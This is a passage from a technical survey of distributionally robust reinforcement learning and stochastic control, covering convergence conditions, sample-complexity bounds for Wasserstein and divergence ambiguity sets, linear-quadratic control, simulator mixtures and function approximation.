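The condition becomes very strict as the discount factor approaches 1. At 0.98, no transition may become more than about 2% more likely. If the true chance that a price rises is 0.5, a trader estimating it needs more than 9,000 observed price changes to get a 95% confidence interval narrow enough to satisfy the condition. Transitions that end the process are exempt, which helps with problems such as when to exercise an option. But the exemption doesn't extend to other states that need no approximation. *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*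 (Tamar, Xu and Mannor, 2013), an earlier version of the work, reports that the iteration may diverge even if the condition fails only in a single state whose value is stored exactly.

Zhou and colleagues found a more basic problem. They prove that, for any divergence ball and any positive radius, some well-behaved nominal model violates the condition. Li and colleagues add that it can fail whatever the discount factor. It fails because the adversary can greatly increase the probability of a rare transition. For example, a chi-squared ball of radius 0.04 lets the adversary raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.0021, a ratio of 21, so the condition would require a discount factor below 0.048. In a continuous space, every nominal law with a density has this problem, because the adversary can pick a region so small that multiplying its probability by 1,000 barely changes the divergence. The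 same is true of any larger multiple, so no divergence ball around such a law satisfies the condition for any positive discount factor.

Violating the condition doesn't imply divergence, however, and for chi-squared balls there is a better test. The difference between the two Bellman results at $x$ was at most $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P|y-z|$. Writing $L$ for the likelihood ratio between $P$ and $\hat P$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

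$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\bigl[L\,|y-z|\bigr] \le \gamma\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[L^2]}\ \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}|y-z|^2}.$$

In a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, defined without the factor of one half, the mean square of $L$ is at most $1+\rho$. The projected iteration therefore converges whenever $\gamma\sqrt{1+\rho} < 1$, however rare some transitions are. At a radius of 0.04, it converges for any discount factor up to 0.98. *Robust Actor-Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* uses the same limit on the adversary's densities to bound errors in the robust value in terms of errors on the training data. The argument doesn't cover KL balls, which put no general limit on the mean square of $L$, or total variation balls.

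In the two-state problem every radius can be translated into total variation, which makes the tests comparable:

| Total variation radius | Largest likelihood ratio | Factor per step, negative weight | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 | 1.11 | 0.84 | Density-ratio condition fails above this |
| 0.24 | 1.48 | 0.94 | Chi-squared test fails above this |
| 0.35 | 1.70 | 1.00 | Iteration diverges above this |
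| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.08 | Adversary chooses the next state freely |

Even the better test requires small ambiguity sets when the horizon is long. At a discount factor of 0.99, the chi-squared radius must stay below about 0.02. Zhou and colleagues designed two other kinds of set to avoid this problem, but Li and colleagues point out that these must also shrink in proportion to $1-\gamma$.

Tamar and colleagues did not find the condition a serious limitation in practice. They trained option-trading policies with a discount factor of 0.98 and an ambiguity set that violated it severely, and had no convergence problems. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because an option expires on a fixed date, while the divergence in the two-state problem builds up over an unlimited number of steps.

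The choice of features can also rule out divergence. Grid cells, nearest neighbours and kernel smoothing set each fitted value to an average of targets, and the error of an average can't exceed the largest error among those targets. Both halves of the iteration then shrink or preserve the largest error, and the process converges for every ambiguity set and discount factor. In the two-state problem, putting both states in one cell changes the features to 1 and 1, and the weight is multiplied by 0.9 at each step whatever the adversary does. For the drone, guaranteeing convergence this way at a spacing of 0.1 requires the million cells that the features were meant to replace.

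## What can be proved when the dynamics are known and only the noise is uncertain?

If a controller knows $f$ and can record the noise, it can use each observation for every state and action, so it doesn't need separate data for every cell of a grid. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on continuous state spaces, prove that for Wasserstein balls the largest error over all states shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ observations, the same rate as for a single average. This needs proof because all the state-action pairs rely on the same observations, and with infinitely many pairs, those observations could always be badly misleading for at least one.

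The controller gives each recorded noise value probability $1/n$, centres the ball on this empirical law, and solves the robust Bellman equation to get $\hat u$. Let $u^*$ be the solution for a ball of the same radius around the true nominal law. The theorems bound the largest difference between $\hat u$ and $u^*$ over all states, with a chosen probability $1-\eta$. They require that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the sets of states and actions are bounded, and that, for every noise value $w$, $u^*(f(x,a,w))$ changes by at most $\ell$ per unit change in the state or action.

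### From the whole future to a family of averages

Let $T$ be the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation with the true ball, $\hat T$ the same with the empirical ball, and $\|\cdot\|$ the largest absolute value over all states. Since $\hat u = \hat T\hat u$ and $u^* = Tu^*$,

$$\|\hat u-u^*\| \le \|\hat T\hat u-\hat Tu^*\| + \|\hat Tu^*-Tu^*\| \le \gamma\,\|\hat u-u^*\| + \|\hat Tu^*-Tu^*\|.$$

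Rearranging gives

$$\|\hat u-u^*\| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|\hat Tu^*-Tu^*\|.$$

The error over the whole future is now at most a multiple of the error from applying one Bellman update to the true solution $u^*$. This helps because $u^*$, unlike the estimated solution $\hat u$, doesn't depend on the samples. In finite problems, Shi and colleagues used auxiliary models to handle the dependence of $\hat u$ on the samples. Working with $u^*$ is much simpler, but the resulting error bound grows faster with the horizon.

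The dual formula then turns the worst cases into averages. For a Wasserstein ball, each worst case is a maximum over the transport price $\lambda$. Two maxima can't differ by more than the largest difference at a single $\lambda$, where the term $-\lambda\delta$ cancels. What remains is the gap between the sample average and the expectation of the function

$$g_{x,a,\lambda}(w) = \inf_y\bigl\{u^*(f(x,a,y)) + \lambda\,c(w,y)\bigr\}.$$

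The proof has to bound this gap for every state, action and price at once. For one function with values between 0 and $B$, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of $n$ samples differs from the expectation by more than $t$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2/B^2}$. For $N$ functions, the probability that at least one average is off by more than $t$ is at most $N$ times this bound. The bound shrinks exponentially in $n$, so the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of $N$. For example, a grid with six state coordinates and 1,000 values for each has $10^{18}$ points. Bounding the error at all of them with 95% confidence takes only about 12 times as many samples as bounding it at one. A learner that didn't know $f$ would need samples in every grid cell.

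Smoothness takes care of the points between the grid points. If $c_{\max}$ is the largest transport cost, two functions in the family differ by at most

$$\ell\,(|x-x'|+|a-a'|) + c_{\max}|\lambda-\lambda'|.$$

The grid is finite because the spaces are bounded and $\lambda$ never has to exceed $1/((1-\gamma)\delta)$. A single grid would have to get finer as $n$ grows, which would add a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$ to the error. Wang and colleagues avoid this factor for Wasserstein balls by chaining, which uses a sequence of ever finer grids and relies on neighbouring functions having similar errors.

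Dimension therefore affects the constant and not the exponent. With $d_X$ state coordinates and $d_A$ action coordinates, the bound for an aware adversary contains the factor $\sqrt{d_X+d_A}$. The number of noise coordinates doesn't appear in the bound.

### Slower rates for some divergence balls

For $f_k$ balls the error shrinks as

$$n^{-1/\max(k',\,2)}, \qquad k' = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. The proof has the same structure but uses an error bound from Duchi and Namkoong for the worst-case averages. The rates apply to both kinds of adversary, though the theorems for the unaware one assume finitely many actions.

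| $k$ | $k'$ | Error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| 2 | 2 | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | $n^{-1/3}$ | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 5 | $n^{-1/5}$ | 32 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | $n^{-1/11}$ | 2,048 times |

Rare outcomes explain the slower rates. Suppose a machine earns 1 a day but nothing on days when it breaks down, and the nominal probability of a breakdown is 1 in 1,000. A record of 1,000 days has a 37% chance of containing no breakdown. The ball around such a record excludes breakdowns, so the estimated worst-case probability of one is zero. But in the ball around the true law, with $k = 1.5$ and a radius of 1, the adversary can raise that probability to 9.2%. With 8,000 days of records and a breakdown probability of 1 in 8,000, the chance of seeing no breakdown is again 37%, and the true worst case is 4.4%, so eight times as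 much data roughly halves the error.

For any fixed law with finitely many noise values, the error eventually falls as $1/\sqrt n$, because every possible value appears once the sample is large enough. The slower rate arises because the guarantee must hold for every law at each sample size.

These theorems do not cover KL, the limit as $k$ falls to 1, and the machine example shows why. With a KL radius of 1, a breakdown with a nominal probability of 1 in 1,000 has a worst-case probability of 22%, and one with a nominal probability of one in a million still has a worst-case probability of 9.5%. A thousand times more data therefore reduces the error by little more than half. The finite-space bounds for KL avoid this problem by letting the amount of data required grow with $1/p_\wedge$, where $p_\wedge$ is the smallest positive nominal probability. A KL guarantee for a continuous noise law would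 need some other assumption about rare outcomes.

### Why no method has a better rate

Wang and colleagues prove matching lower bounds with an example in which the controller has no influence. Today's reward is the current state $x$, and the next state is simply the noise. If $m$ is the worst-case mean of the noise, the robust value is

$$u^*(x) = x + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,m.$$

Learning the value is then the same task as learning $m$. Suppose the noise is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is either 0.5 or slightly higher. If the two candidates differ by about $1/\sqrt n$, no test on $n$ samples can reliably tell them apart, yet the values differ by about $1/\sqrt n$ times the horizon. Any method must therefore make an error of that order under one of the two laws. For a Wasserstein ball with squared distance as the cost, the paper states the lower bound as

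$$\frac{1}{32\,(1-\gamma)\sqrt n}.$$

The theorem has no stated limit on the radius, but its proof requires a radius of at most 0.5. Some limit is necessary because, if the ball contains every noise distribution, the controller can determine the worst case without any data.

The lower bounds hold even for estimating the value at a single state. The difficulty is learning the noise distribution, and having infinitely many states does not worsen the rate.

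Wang and colleagues show that their upper and lower bounds match in $n$, which is all they set out to show, but the bounds differ in $\gamma$. The upper bounds on the error grow as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the lower bounds as $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is a factor of 100 in the error, or 10,000 in the data needed to reach a given error.

The constants are also much too large for planning how much data to collect. In the lower-bound example, states and noise lie between 0 and 1 and the transport cost is distance. With a radius of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the upper bound requires about 6 billion observations to guarantee an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence. The worst-case mean in this example is the nominal mean minus 0.1, so a direct calculation is possible. It shows that about 78 observations are enough when the noise is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

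These theorems concern the value function, but the controller needs a policy. Let $E$ be the bound on the value error that the one-step argument gives. The policy that looks best under $\hat u$ and the empirical ball then falls short of the Bellman maximum by at most $2E$ in each state, so its robust value is within

$$\frac{2E}{1-\gamma}$$

of the best possible. The rate in $n$ stays the same, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the constant is 20 times as large.

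### When the conditions hold

The smoothness condition applies to $u^*$, which the controller doesn't know in advance. One way to check it is through the reward and the dynamics. Suppose that moving the state by one unit changes the reward by at most $L_r$ and the next state by at most $L_f$. If $\gamma L_f < 1$, the robust value changes by at most

$$\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L_f}.$$

In the queue, $L_f = 1$, so the limit is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9, as before. In the portfolio, if an asset can gain 5% in a period and the discount factor is 0.98, then $\gamma L_f$ is about 1.03, so this test is inconclusive.

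A penalty that applies as soon as a wait exceeds 10 minutes breaks the condition, because the value jumps there. In the queue, this is probably only a limitation of the proof, because the value always falls as the wait gets longer, and averages of bounded monotone functions of one variable also converge uniformly at the rate $1/\sqrt n$.

As written, neither of the paper's two applications meets the other conditions. The investor can make trades of any size, and waiting times in the workshop have no upper limit. A modeller can make the workshop queue meet the conditions by turning customers away when the wait reaches an hour, setting a minimum service rate, and rescaling the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The minimum rate is necessary because service takes $1/a$ minutes, which changes very quickly when the rate $a$ is close to zero.

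Small ambiguity sets cause a different problem. The Wasserstein bound allows prices up to $1/((1-\gamma)\delta)$, so its constant grows in proportion to $1/\delta$ as the radius shrinks. If the radius itself shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, the bound doesn't improve with more data. The $f_k$ bound has a similar flaw, since it contains the factor

$$\frac{c_k(\delta)}{c_k(\delta)-1},$$

where $c_k(\delta)$ is the constant from the $f_k$ dual. At $k=2$ and a radius of 0.02, this factor is about 51. The theorems are therefore most informative for a fixed radius, chosen to cover a real change in the environment.

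The growth at small radii is a flaw in the proof, as it was in the early total variation bounds for finite spaces. For Wasserstein balls with distance as the transport cost, it disappears if we also assume that a unit change in the noise changes the next value by at most $L$. The adversary then gains nothing by moving probability when the penalty per unit of distance, $\lambda$, exceeds $L$, so the proof can limit $\lambda$ to the range from 0 to $L$, whatever the radius. Wang and colleagues assume smoothness only in the state and action, so they can't use this limit.

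Against an unaware adversary, the family of functions must also cover every way of randomising over actions. With finitely many actions, this adds one number per action, and the constant grows as $\sqrt{d_X+|A|}$. Wang and colleagues say they don't know whether the same rate holds on a continuum of actions, but they explain in the appendix to their 2024 version that it does if a few parameters describe the controller's choices, as with normal distributions with variable mean and spread. For Wasserstein balls, the argument also seems to extend to all distributions over a single continuous action, such as the service rate, because chaining can handle the set of distributions on an interval. With three or more action coordinates, the set of distributions is too large for this proof to give $1/\sqrt n$.

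### Solving the estimated equation

The theorems assume an exact solution $\hat u$, but on a continuous space the controller can only approximate it. For $f_k$ balls, Wang and colleagues propose an actor-critic algorithm, which trains one neural network for the value and another for the policy. Against an aware adversary, each round works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of states from a distribution that covers the whole state space.
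2. For each state, take the action that the policy network recommends and use $f$ to compute the next state for every recorded noise value.
3. Find the best dual threshold for each state by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains it.
4. Change the value network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.
5. Change the policy network to increase the right-hand side.

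Steps 4 and 5 need the slope of a worst case, which itself involves a maximisation over the threshold. By the envelope theorem, the algorithm can treat the best threshold as a constant when computing this slope, because a small change in the threshold has no first-order effect there. A correct implementation uses the dual with $(\beta - V)_+$, where $\beta$ is the threshold and $V$ the next value. The paper prints $(V - \beta)_+$, which would make the maximum infinite.

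The algorithm runs all the recorded noise through $f$ at once, so it computes the exact worst case for the empirical ball and the current value network. This avoids the bias that affects robust Q-learning when it updates from one transition at a time. But the algorithm fits the Bellman equation by least squares, so false minima remain possible, and Wang and colleagues don't prove that it converges. If the two sides of the equation differ by at most $\rho$ in every state, the value network is within $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ of the solution for its policy. However, training reduces the average squared difference, which can be small even when $\rho$ is large.

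With an unaware adversary, the policy must randomise over a continuum of actions. Wang and colleagues use a network that takes the state and a normally distributed random vector as inputs and returns an action. Different draws of the vector give different actions in the same state, and training shapes the distribution of these actions without needing a formula for it.

The conference paper contains no experiments. In slides from 2025, Wang and colleagues study data-driven inventory control, including demand that is correlated over time. Correlated demand is a natural test because standard control theory assumes independent noise. In the shop, suppose the probability of high demand is 0.7 after a high-demand day and 0.3 after a low-demand day. High demand still occurs on half of all days, so a nominal model with independent days gives it probability 0.5 every day. A ball that allows any probability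 from 0.3 to 0.7 each day covers the true behaviour, since the adversary can react to yesterday's demand. The shop also needs about 2.3 times as many days of records to estimate average demand as accurately as it could if demand were independent.

The Isaac Newton Institute's abstract for a later talk on the same research, *Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, also lists dynamic games among the systems whose design determines $f$.

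### Floors that hold under the true law

Insoon Yang's *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control* (2021) also centres a Wasserstein ball on recorded noise. Its adversary sees the current action. Yang gives value and policy iteration algorithms with explicit limits on the number of iterations. The statistical guarantee requires a ball large enough to contain the true noise distribution.

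The required radius can be large. If the noise has $d > 2$ coordinates, the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions typically shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. For a portfolio of ten assets, halving the radius then takes about 1,000 times as much data.

The bounds of Wang and colleagues can give a floor without this requirement. Suppose the law after deployment stays within $\delta$ of the true nominal law. The learned policy then earns at least

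$$\hat u - E - \frac{2E}{1-\gamma},$$

with the chosen confidence, even if the ball around the records contains neither law. For a fixed radius, the deduction shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ however many assets there are. With the published constants it would be far too large to use, but the rate suggests that covering the true law with a ball is an inefficient way to account for sampling error.

### Exact solutions for linear systems

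In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the state, action and noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. States and costs have no upper limit, so the bounds above don't apply, but this structure allows an exact solution. *Distributional robustness in minimax linear quadratic control with Wasserstein distance* (Kim and Yang, 2023) replaces the fixed radius with a penalty. The adversary may move the noise any distance, but $\lambda$ times the squared distance is subtracted from the cost it maximizes.

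For example, let the next state be $x + a + w$ and the cost of each step $x^2 + a^2$, with noise that averages zero and a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the future cost from a state $s$ is $Ps^2$ plus a constant. If $\lambda > P$, the adversary's best response is to multiply the next state by $\lambda/(\lambda-P)$. After subtracting the penalty, the controller faces a future cost with the larger coefficient

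$$\tilde P = \frac{\lambda P}{\lambda - P}.$$

The controller then solves an ordinary quadratic problem, which gives

$$P = 1 + \frac{0.9\,\tilde P}{1 + 0.9\,\tilde P}.$$

This is a Riccati equation. Without an adversary, $\tilde P = P$, and the best action is about $-0.59x$. With $\lambda = 5$ it is about $-0.70x$, so the robust controller pushes the system back towards zero more strongly. If $\lambda$ is 2 or less, the penalty for distorting the noise is too small for any policy to keep the worst-case cost finite.

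Kim and Yang prove the corresponding result for systems with many coordinates. They give conditions under which the Riccati recursion converges and the controlled system is stable, along with a probabilistic guarantee of performance under the true noise distribution. But the radius that a penalty protects against varies with the state. In the example with $\lambda = 5$, the adversary moves the noise by about half the size of the undisturbed next state, so it makes larger changes when the system is far from zero.

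Taskesen, Iancu and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2024), study a controller that sees only noisy measurements of the state, with the noise distributions confined to fixed Wasserstein balls. The balls are centred on Gaussian distributions, but the adversary may choose non-Gaussian ones. They prove that a policy linear in the observations is still optimal, as in the classical problem, and that a worst-case distribution is Gaussian. The adversary therefore only needs to search over covariance matrices. They take the centres of the balls as given, so their theorem doesn't address how many samples are needed to estimate them.

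## What can be proved when the transition law must be learned in a continuous space?

If the controller doesn't know $f$ or can't record the noise, a guarantee for a continuous space needs some other assumption that links the states. Some of these assumptions are about the transition law, for example that it combines a few unknown laws or a list of simulators. Others are about the functions that represent the values.

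### Sets built on a few latent factors

In Goyal and Grand-Clément's factor model, every transition law is a mixture of $d$ shared laws $w_i$, with weights $u_i(s,a)$ that the controller knows. Learning theorists call this a linear model. They put a ball around each $w_i$ and call the resulting ambiguity set d-rectangular, because the adversary chooses a law from each ball separately.

If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the worst-case next value is

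$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i(s,a)\, v_i, \qquad v_i = \inf_{w \in \mathcal{P}_i} \mathbb{E}_w[V],$$

where $\mathcal{P}_i$ is the ball around $w_i$. The controller has to find only $d$ worst cases, however many states there are. With four factors, the workshop with 500 state-action pairs needs four. The numbers $v_i$ are also the same for every action, so seeing the action gives the adversary no advantage.

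Putting the balls around the transition laws themselves would lose this linear form. Suppose one factor always leads to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 10, and put an $f_2$ ball of radius 0.02 around each transition law. An action with all its weight on one factor has a deterministic outcome, so its worst-case value stays at 0 or 10. An action with weight 0.5 on each has a worst-case value of 4, but a linear function would give 5. With a d-rectangular set the value is 5, but only because the adversary can't change the weights. The factors are deterministic here, so an $f_2$ or KL adversary can't change them either.

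The $v_i$ can be learned by regression. For a KL ball, the dual formula requires the average of $e^{-V/\lambda}$ under each $w_i$. The expected value of $e^{-V/\lambda}$ after a given state and action is a weighted sum of these averages, with known weights, so least squares can recover the averages from observed transitions. The weights must vary enough across the data to distinguish the $d$ factors, but the data don't need to contain every state.

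*Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to learn a policy from $K$ recorded episodes. The policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, at a rate that depends on $d$ and not on the number of states. *Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Xu, 2024) extends the approach to a learner that collects its own data, using total variation balls around the factors. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (December 2025) claims near-optimal rates for linear models as a special case of a broader theory.

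Few physical systems fit a linear model with a small $d$. Such a model draws the next state from one of the same $d$ laws, whatever the current state. A drone moves only a little in each step, so drones at opposite ends of a field need different laws. If $N$ state-action pairs lead to $N$ regions that don't overlap, $d$ must be at least $N$. At a resolution of 0.1 in six coordinates, that can again mean a million. Linear models are better suited to systems whose next state depends on a few regimes, such as demand that is either seasonal or normal, than to robots.

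### Mixtures of simulators

An engineer often has something more specific than unknown factors, namely a simulator with a few uncertain settings. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, put the ball around the weights of a mixture instead of around its component laws. Li and colleagues, in their paper of May 2026 on continuous state spaces, also let the adversary choose the weights. They start from $K$ simulators $P_1, \dots, P_K$, and in each state the adversary picks one set of weights for all actions:

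$$P(B \mid s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \omega_k(s)\, P_k(B \mid s,a).$$

The controller needs to be able to sample from the simulators, but doesn't need formulas for them. The state space is continuous and the number of actions is finite. Because the weights can't depend on the action, this adversary is current-action-unaware, and the controller may have to randomise.

In the inventory example, the simulators could represent low, normal and peak demand. An expert can judge such a list more easily than a KL radius. If daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, raising its mean from 1 to 2 gives a KL divergence of 0.386, while raising it from 100 to 101 gives 0.005. Covering the same error of one customer a day therefore requires a radius almost 80 times larger when the mean is 1 than when it is 100.

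#### Treating the adversary as a second learner

For a fixed policy, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which its "actions" are the $K$ simulators. The method of Li and colleagues learns the adversary's best rule by repeating these steps:

1. Fix the adversary's current rule, which gives a probability for each simulator in each state.
2. Generate a trajectory. At each step, draw an action from the policy and a simulator from the adversary's rule, and let that simulator produce the next state.
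3. Use temporal-difference learning to fit a linear function $\hat Q(s,a,k)$ to the long-run reward when simulator $k$ produces the next state and the current rule applies afterwards.
4. Shift the adversary's probabilities towards simulators with low estimated values.

If every mixture is allowed, the new probability of simulator $k$ in state $s$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{\lambda_m}\sum_{i=0}^{m} \sqrt{i}\,\hat H_i(s,k)\Bigr),$$

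where $\hat H_i(s,k)$ averages the $i$-th estimate $\hat Q(s,a,k)$ over the policy's actions and $\lambda_m$ controls how quickly the rule changes. The computer evaluates this formula only in states that a trajectory reaches. It never stores a rule for the whole space, and since the estimates are linear in the features, one running sum of feature weights is enough.

#### Why the radius and discount factor no longer matter

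Ordinary approximation could diverge because the data came from the nominal system, while the adversary moved the system to different states. Here the adversary's current rule also generates the data.

Take the two-state problem that diverged earlier, with features 1 and 2 and a discount factor of 0.9. Let simulator 1 always lead to state 1 and simulator 2 to state 2, and suppose the adversary picks simulator 2 with probability $q$. The trajectory then spends a fraction $q$ of its time in state 2, and each projected Bellman step multiplies the weight by

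$$0.9\,\frac{(1+q)^2}{1+3q}.$$

This factor never exceeds 0.9. With data split equally between the states and an adversary that always chose state 2, it was 1.08. The same argument works for every discount factor below 1 and however much the simulators differ, so Li and colleagues need neither the density-ratio condition of Tamar and colleagues nor a small ambiguity set. (The published proof of this step contains an algebraic slip, but the inequality it needs follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.)

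The number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms. There are about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and the number of samples each round needs grows only as $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. This is enough because the estimates in step 3 only have to be nearly right on average, as their random errors cancel over the rounds. If every estimate had to be accurate to within $\varepsilon$, each would need about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and the total would be about $1/\varepsilon^4$. No method can improve on $1/\varepsilon^2$, because if all the simulators are identical the problem is an ordinary MDP, where that lower bound holds.

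To improve the policy, the controller uses the evaluation to set up a small game in each state it visits, with one row per action and one column per simulator. The game's solution gives the new policy's action probabilities in that state, and the method then evaluates the new policy. The same procedure solves two-player zero-sum games with a continuous state space and finitely many actions. Li and colleagues say that it improves on the best known sample bounds for such games over an infinite horizon.

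#### The assumptions behind the bound

The phrase "up to function approximation error" hides a demanding condition. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest error that the linear fit makes for any pair of controller and adversary rules. For evaluating one policy, the theorem allows any target $\varepsilon \ge 8\varepsilon_0/(1-\gamma)$, which is $80\varepsilon_0$ at a discount factor of 0.9. For finding a good policy it requires

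$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{128\,D^2\,\varepsilon_0}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

Here $D \ge 1$ is the largest ratio between how often any pair of rules visits a region and the probability of that region under a chosen distribution of starting states. Even with $D=1$ and values that can reach 10, the features must fit every value function to within 0.000008 to guarantee a shortfall of at most 1. The features would meet this requirement if all the simulators had the linear form of the previous subsection and the rewards were linear in the same features.

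The method also requires the system to mix, meaning that after enough steps the probability of every set of states is close to its long-run value, whatever the starting state. In the inventory example, a policy that never orders anything lets the backlog grow without limit, so there is no long-run distribution. The modeller would have to cap the backlog or restart the system.

Deterministic simulators cause a subtler failure. If each step halves the distance to a target, the system never reaches it, so the target has probability 0 after any finite number of steps but probability 1 in the long-run distribution. Many robot simulators are deterministic, so an engineer would have to add noise to use the theorem.

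Finally, no feature may be redundant in the long run. If the features have length at most 1, the smallest eigenvalue of their second-moment matrix is at most $1/d$, and the formula for the number of samples in each round contains a factor of at least

$$\frac{64\,d^4}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

With ten features and a discount factor of 0.9, this is 6.4 billion. The stated bound for finding a policy also omits a factor of $256D^4/(1-\gamma)^4$, or 2.56 million with $D=1$, for the additional samples needed to make each evaluation accurate enough. The theorem therefore shows how the data requirement grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much data a particular problem needs.

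The proof also has a gap, because it bounds the random errors at one fixed state and then applies that bound to all states at once. A covering argument over the feature values, like the one used for known dynamics, should fix this but would introduce another factor that grows with the number of features.

#### What a finite list leaves out

Suppose a robot pushes a block that slides 10 cm under low friction, 8 cm under medium friction and 6 cm under high friction, with a hole at 8 cm. If the list contains only the low-friction and high-friction simulators, every mixture puts the block at 10 cm or 6 cm. The adversary can't make it fall into the hole, although medium friction would.

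If the best outcome were at 8 cm instead, the two extremes might be enough. In general, the modeller's list must include a setting close to every plausible one. Ten values for each of six uncertain parameters make a million simulators. The bound contains $K$ only through its logarithm, but the features must also describe what each simulator does, and separate features for each simulator would make $d$ at least as large as $K$.

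Li and colleagues suggest drawing the simulators at random from a nominal distribution over the parameters, such as wind conditions taken from weather records. The adversary may then reweight the draws within a divergence ball. They give the resulting error as $1/\sqrt K$ times a polynomial in the number of parameters. This rate can't hold uniformly for every divergence, because the draws can miss a rare gust. Records can miss rare noise in the same way, which is why the rate was slower for $f_k$ balls with $k<2$.

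A list of simulators also can't cover an error they all share. If none of them includes play in the robot's gears, the ambiguity set won't contain the real robot's dynamics, however many friction values the engineer adds. A ball around the kernel could cover such an error, but Li and colleagues leave divergence and Wasserstein balls to future work.

### General function classes

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* uses a separate divergence ball for each state and action. The learner interacts with the nominal system in episodes of $H$ steps, without a simulator or previously collected data. It keeps a class of candidate value functions, such as linear models or neural networks. The paper bounds the regret, measured in robust values, by a quantity that grows more slowly than the number of episodes and doesn't depend on the numbers of states and actions.

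#### Counting surprises

The bound uses the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension instead of those numbers. Each candidate function has a robust Bellman residual, the difference between the two sides of the robust Bellman equation. This residual is zero everywhere for the correct function. The learner tests a candidate by checking its average residual over the states and actions that a policy visits.

Suppose the learner has collected data under the visit distributions $\nu_1, \dots, \nu_n$. A new distribution $\nu$ can still surprise it at scale $\varepsilon$ if some residual $g$ satisfies

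$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\nu_i}[g]\bigr)^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\text{but}\quad \bigl|\mathbb{E}_\nu[g]\bigr| > \varepsilon.$$

The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of distributions in which, for every member, some candidate passes the tests on all earlier distributions but fails the test on that one. All the tests use the same scale, which must be at least $\varepsilon$.

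The algorithm uses this through optimism. In each episode it keeps the candidates that fit the data well enough, chooses the one that predicts the highest value and follows that candidate's policy. The learner loses only if the policy does worse than predicted, in which case the candidate has a large residual at some step and the new data are evidence against it. If the dimension is low, this can't happen often.

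#### When the dimension is small

For a linear model with a d-rectangular set, the residuals are linear in $d$ features, and the dimension is about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. In a finite problem, the dimension is at most about $|S||A|$.

Smoothness alone doesn't keep the dimension small. Suppose the controller can steer the system close to any chosen point, and the residual may be any function of limited steepness. A residual can then be zero at every point tested so far and have a bump at a new one, as long as the points are far enough apart. The dimension is roughly the number of points that fit that far apart, which for the drone is again about a million, the number of cells. It is finite at each scale $\varepsilon$ but grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

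Neural networks can be just as bad. For example, a single unit that computes $\max(0,\, w\cdot x - 0.5)$, where $w$ and $x$ are vectors of length 1, outputs 0.5 at $x=w$ and zero at every $x$ at least 60 degrees away from $w$. In 24 dimensions, it is possible to choose 196,560 such vectors that are all at least 60 degrees apart. If residuals can take this form and policies can reach each of these vectors, a unit with 24 weights has a dimension of at least 196,560 at any scale below 0.5. Real residuals may be better behaved, but nobody can verify this before training because they depend on the unknown transition law.

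The claim that the regret depends only on the robust Bellman-Eluder dimension is also hard to reconcile with the lower bound of He and colleagues, which grows with the ratio $C$ between worst-case and training visits. In their small finite problems, $C$ can be exponentially large, while the dimension is at most about $|S||A|$. A regret bound that depended only on the dimension would contradict the lower bound, so the assumptions or the constants must involve something equivalent to $C$.

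#### Computation and scope

The most optimistic candidate is easy to find in a short list of functions. With neural networks, finding it requires maximising over all weight settings that fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting one, and no known method does this both efficiently and reliably. Gradient training can search for a good candidate, but the regret bound assumes that the algorithm finds the most optimistic one.

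The paper's states and actions are also finite. Because the bound doesn't grow with their number, it is informative for very large problems, and an extension to continuous ones seems plausible. That extension would still need continuity conditions like those of the existence theory. Total variation balls, unlike KL and chi-squared balls, also require an assumption that stops the adversary from sending the system to states it can't reach in training.

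### Policy gradients for Wasserstein balls

Unlike the sets in the last two approaches, Wasserstein balls around the transition law also cover positions that the simulators or the nominal system never produce. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) studies these balls for problems with a fixed number of steps $T$. The adversary sees the action, and the controller adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a randomised policy $\pi_\theta$ in the direction that raises its robust value $J(\theta)$.

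The difficulty is that the worst-case law changes whenever the policy does. If that law is unique at each step, and so is the dual price $\lambda$, then under certain stability conditions an envelope argument applies again, and the controller can hold the law fixed and use the ordinary policy gradient:

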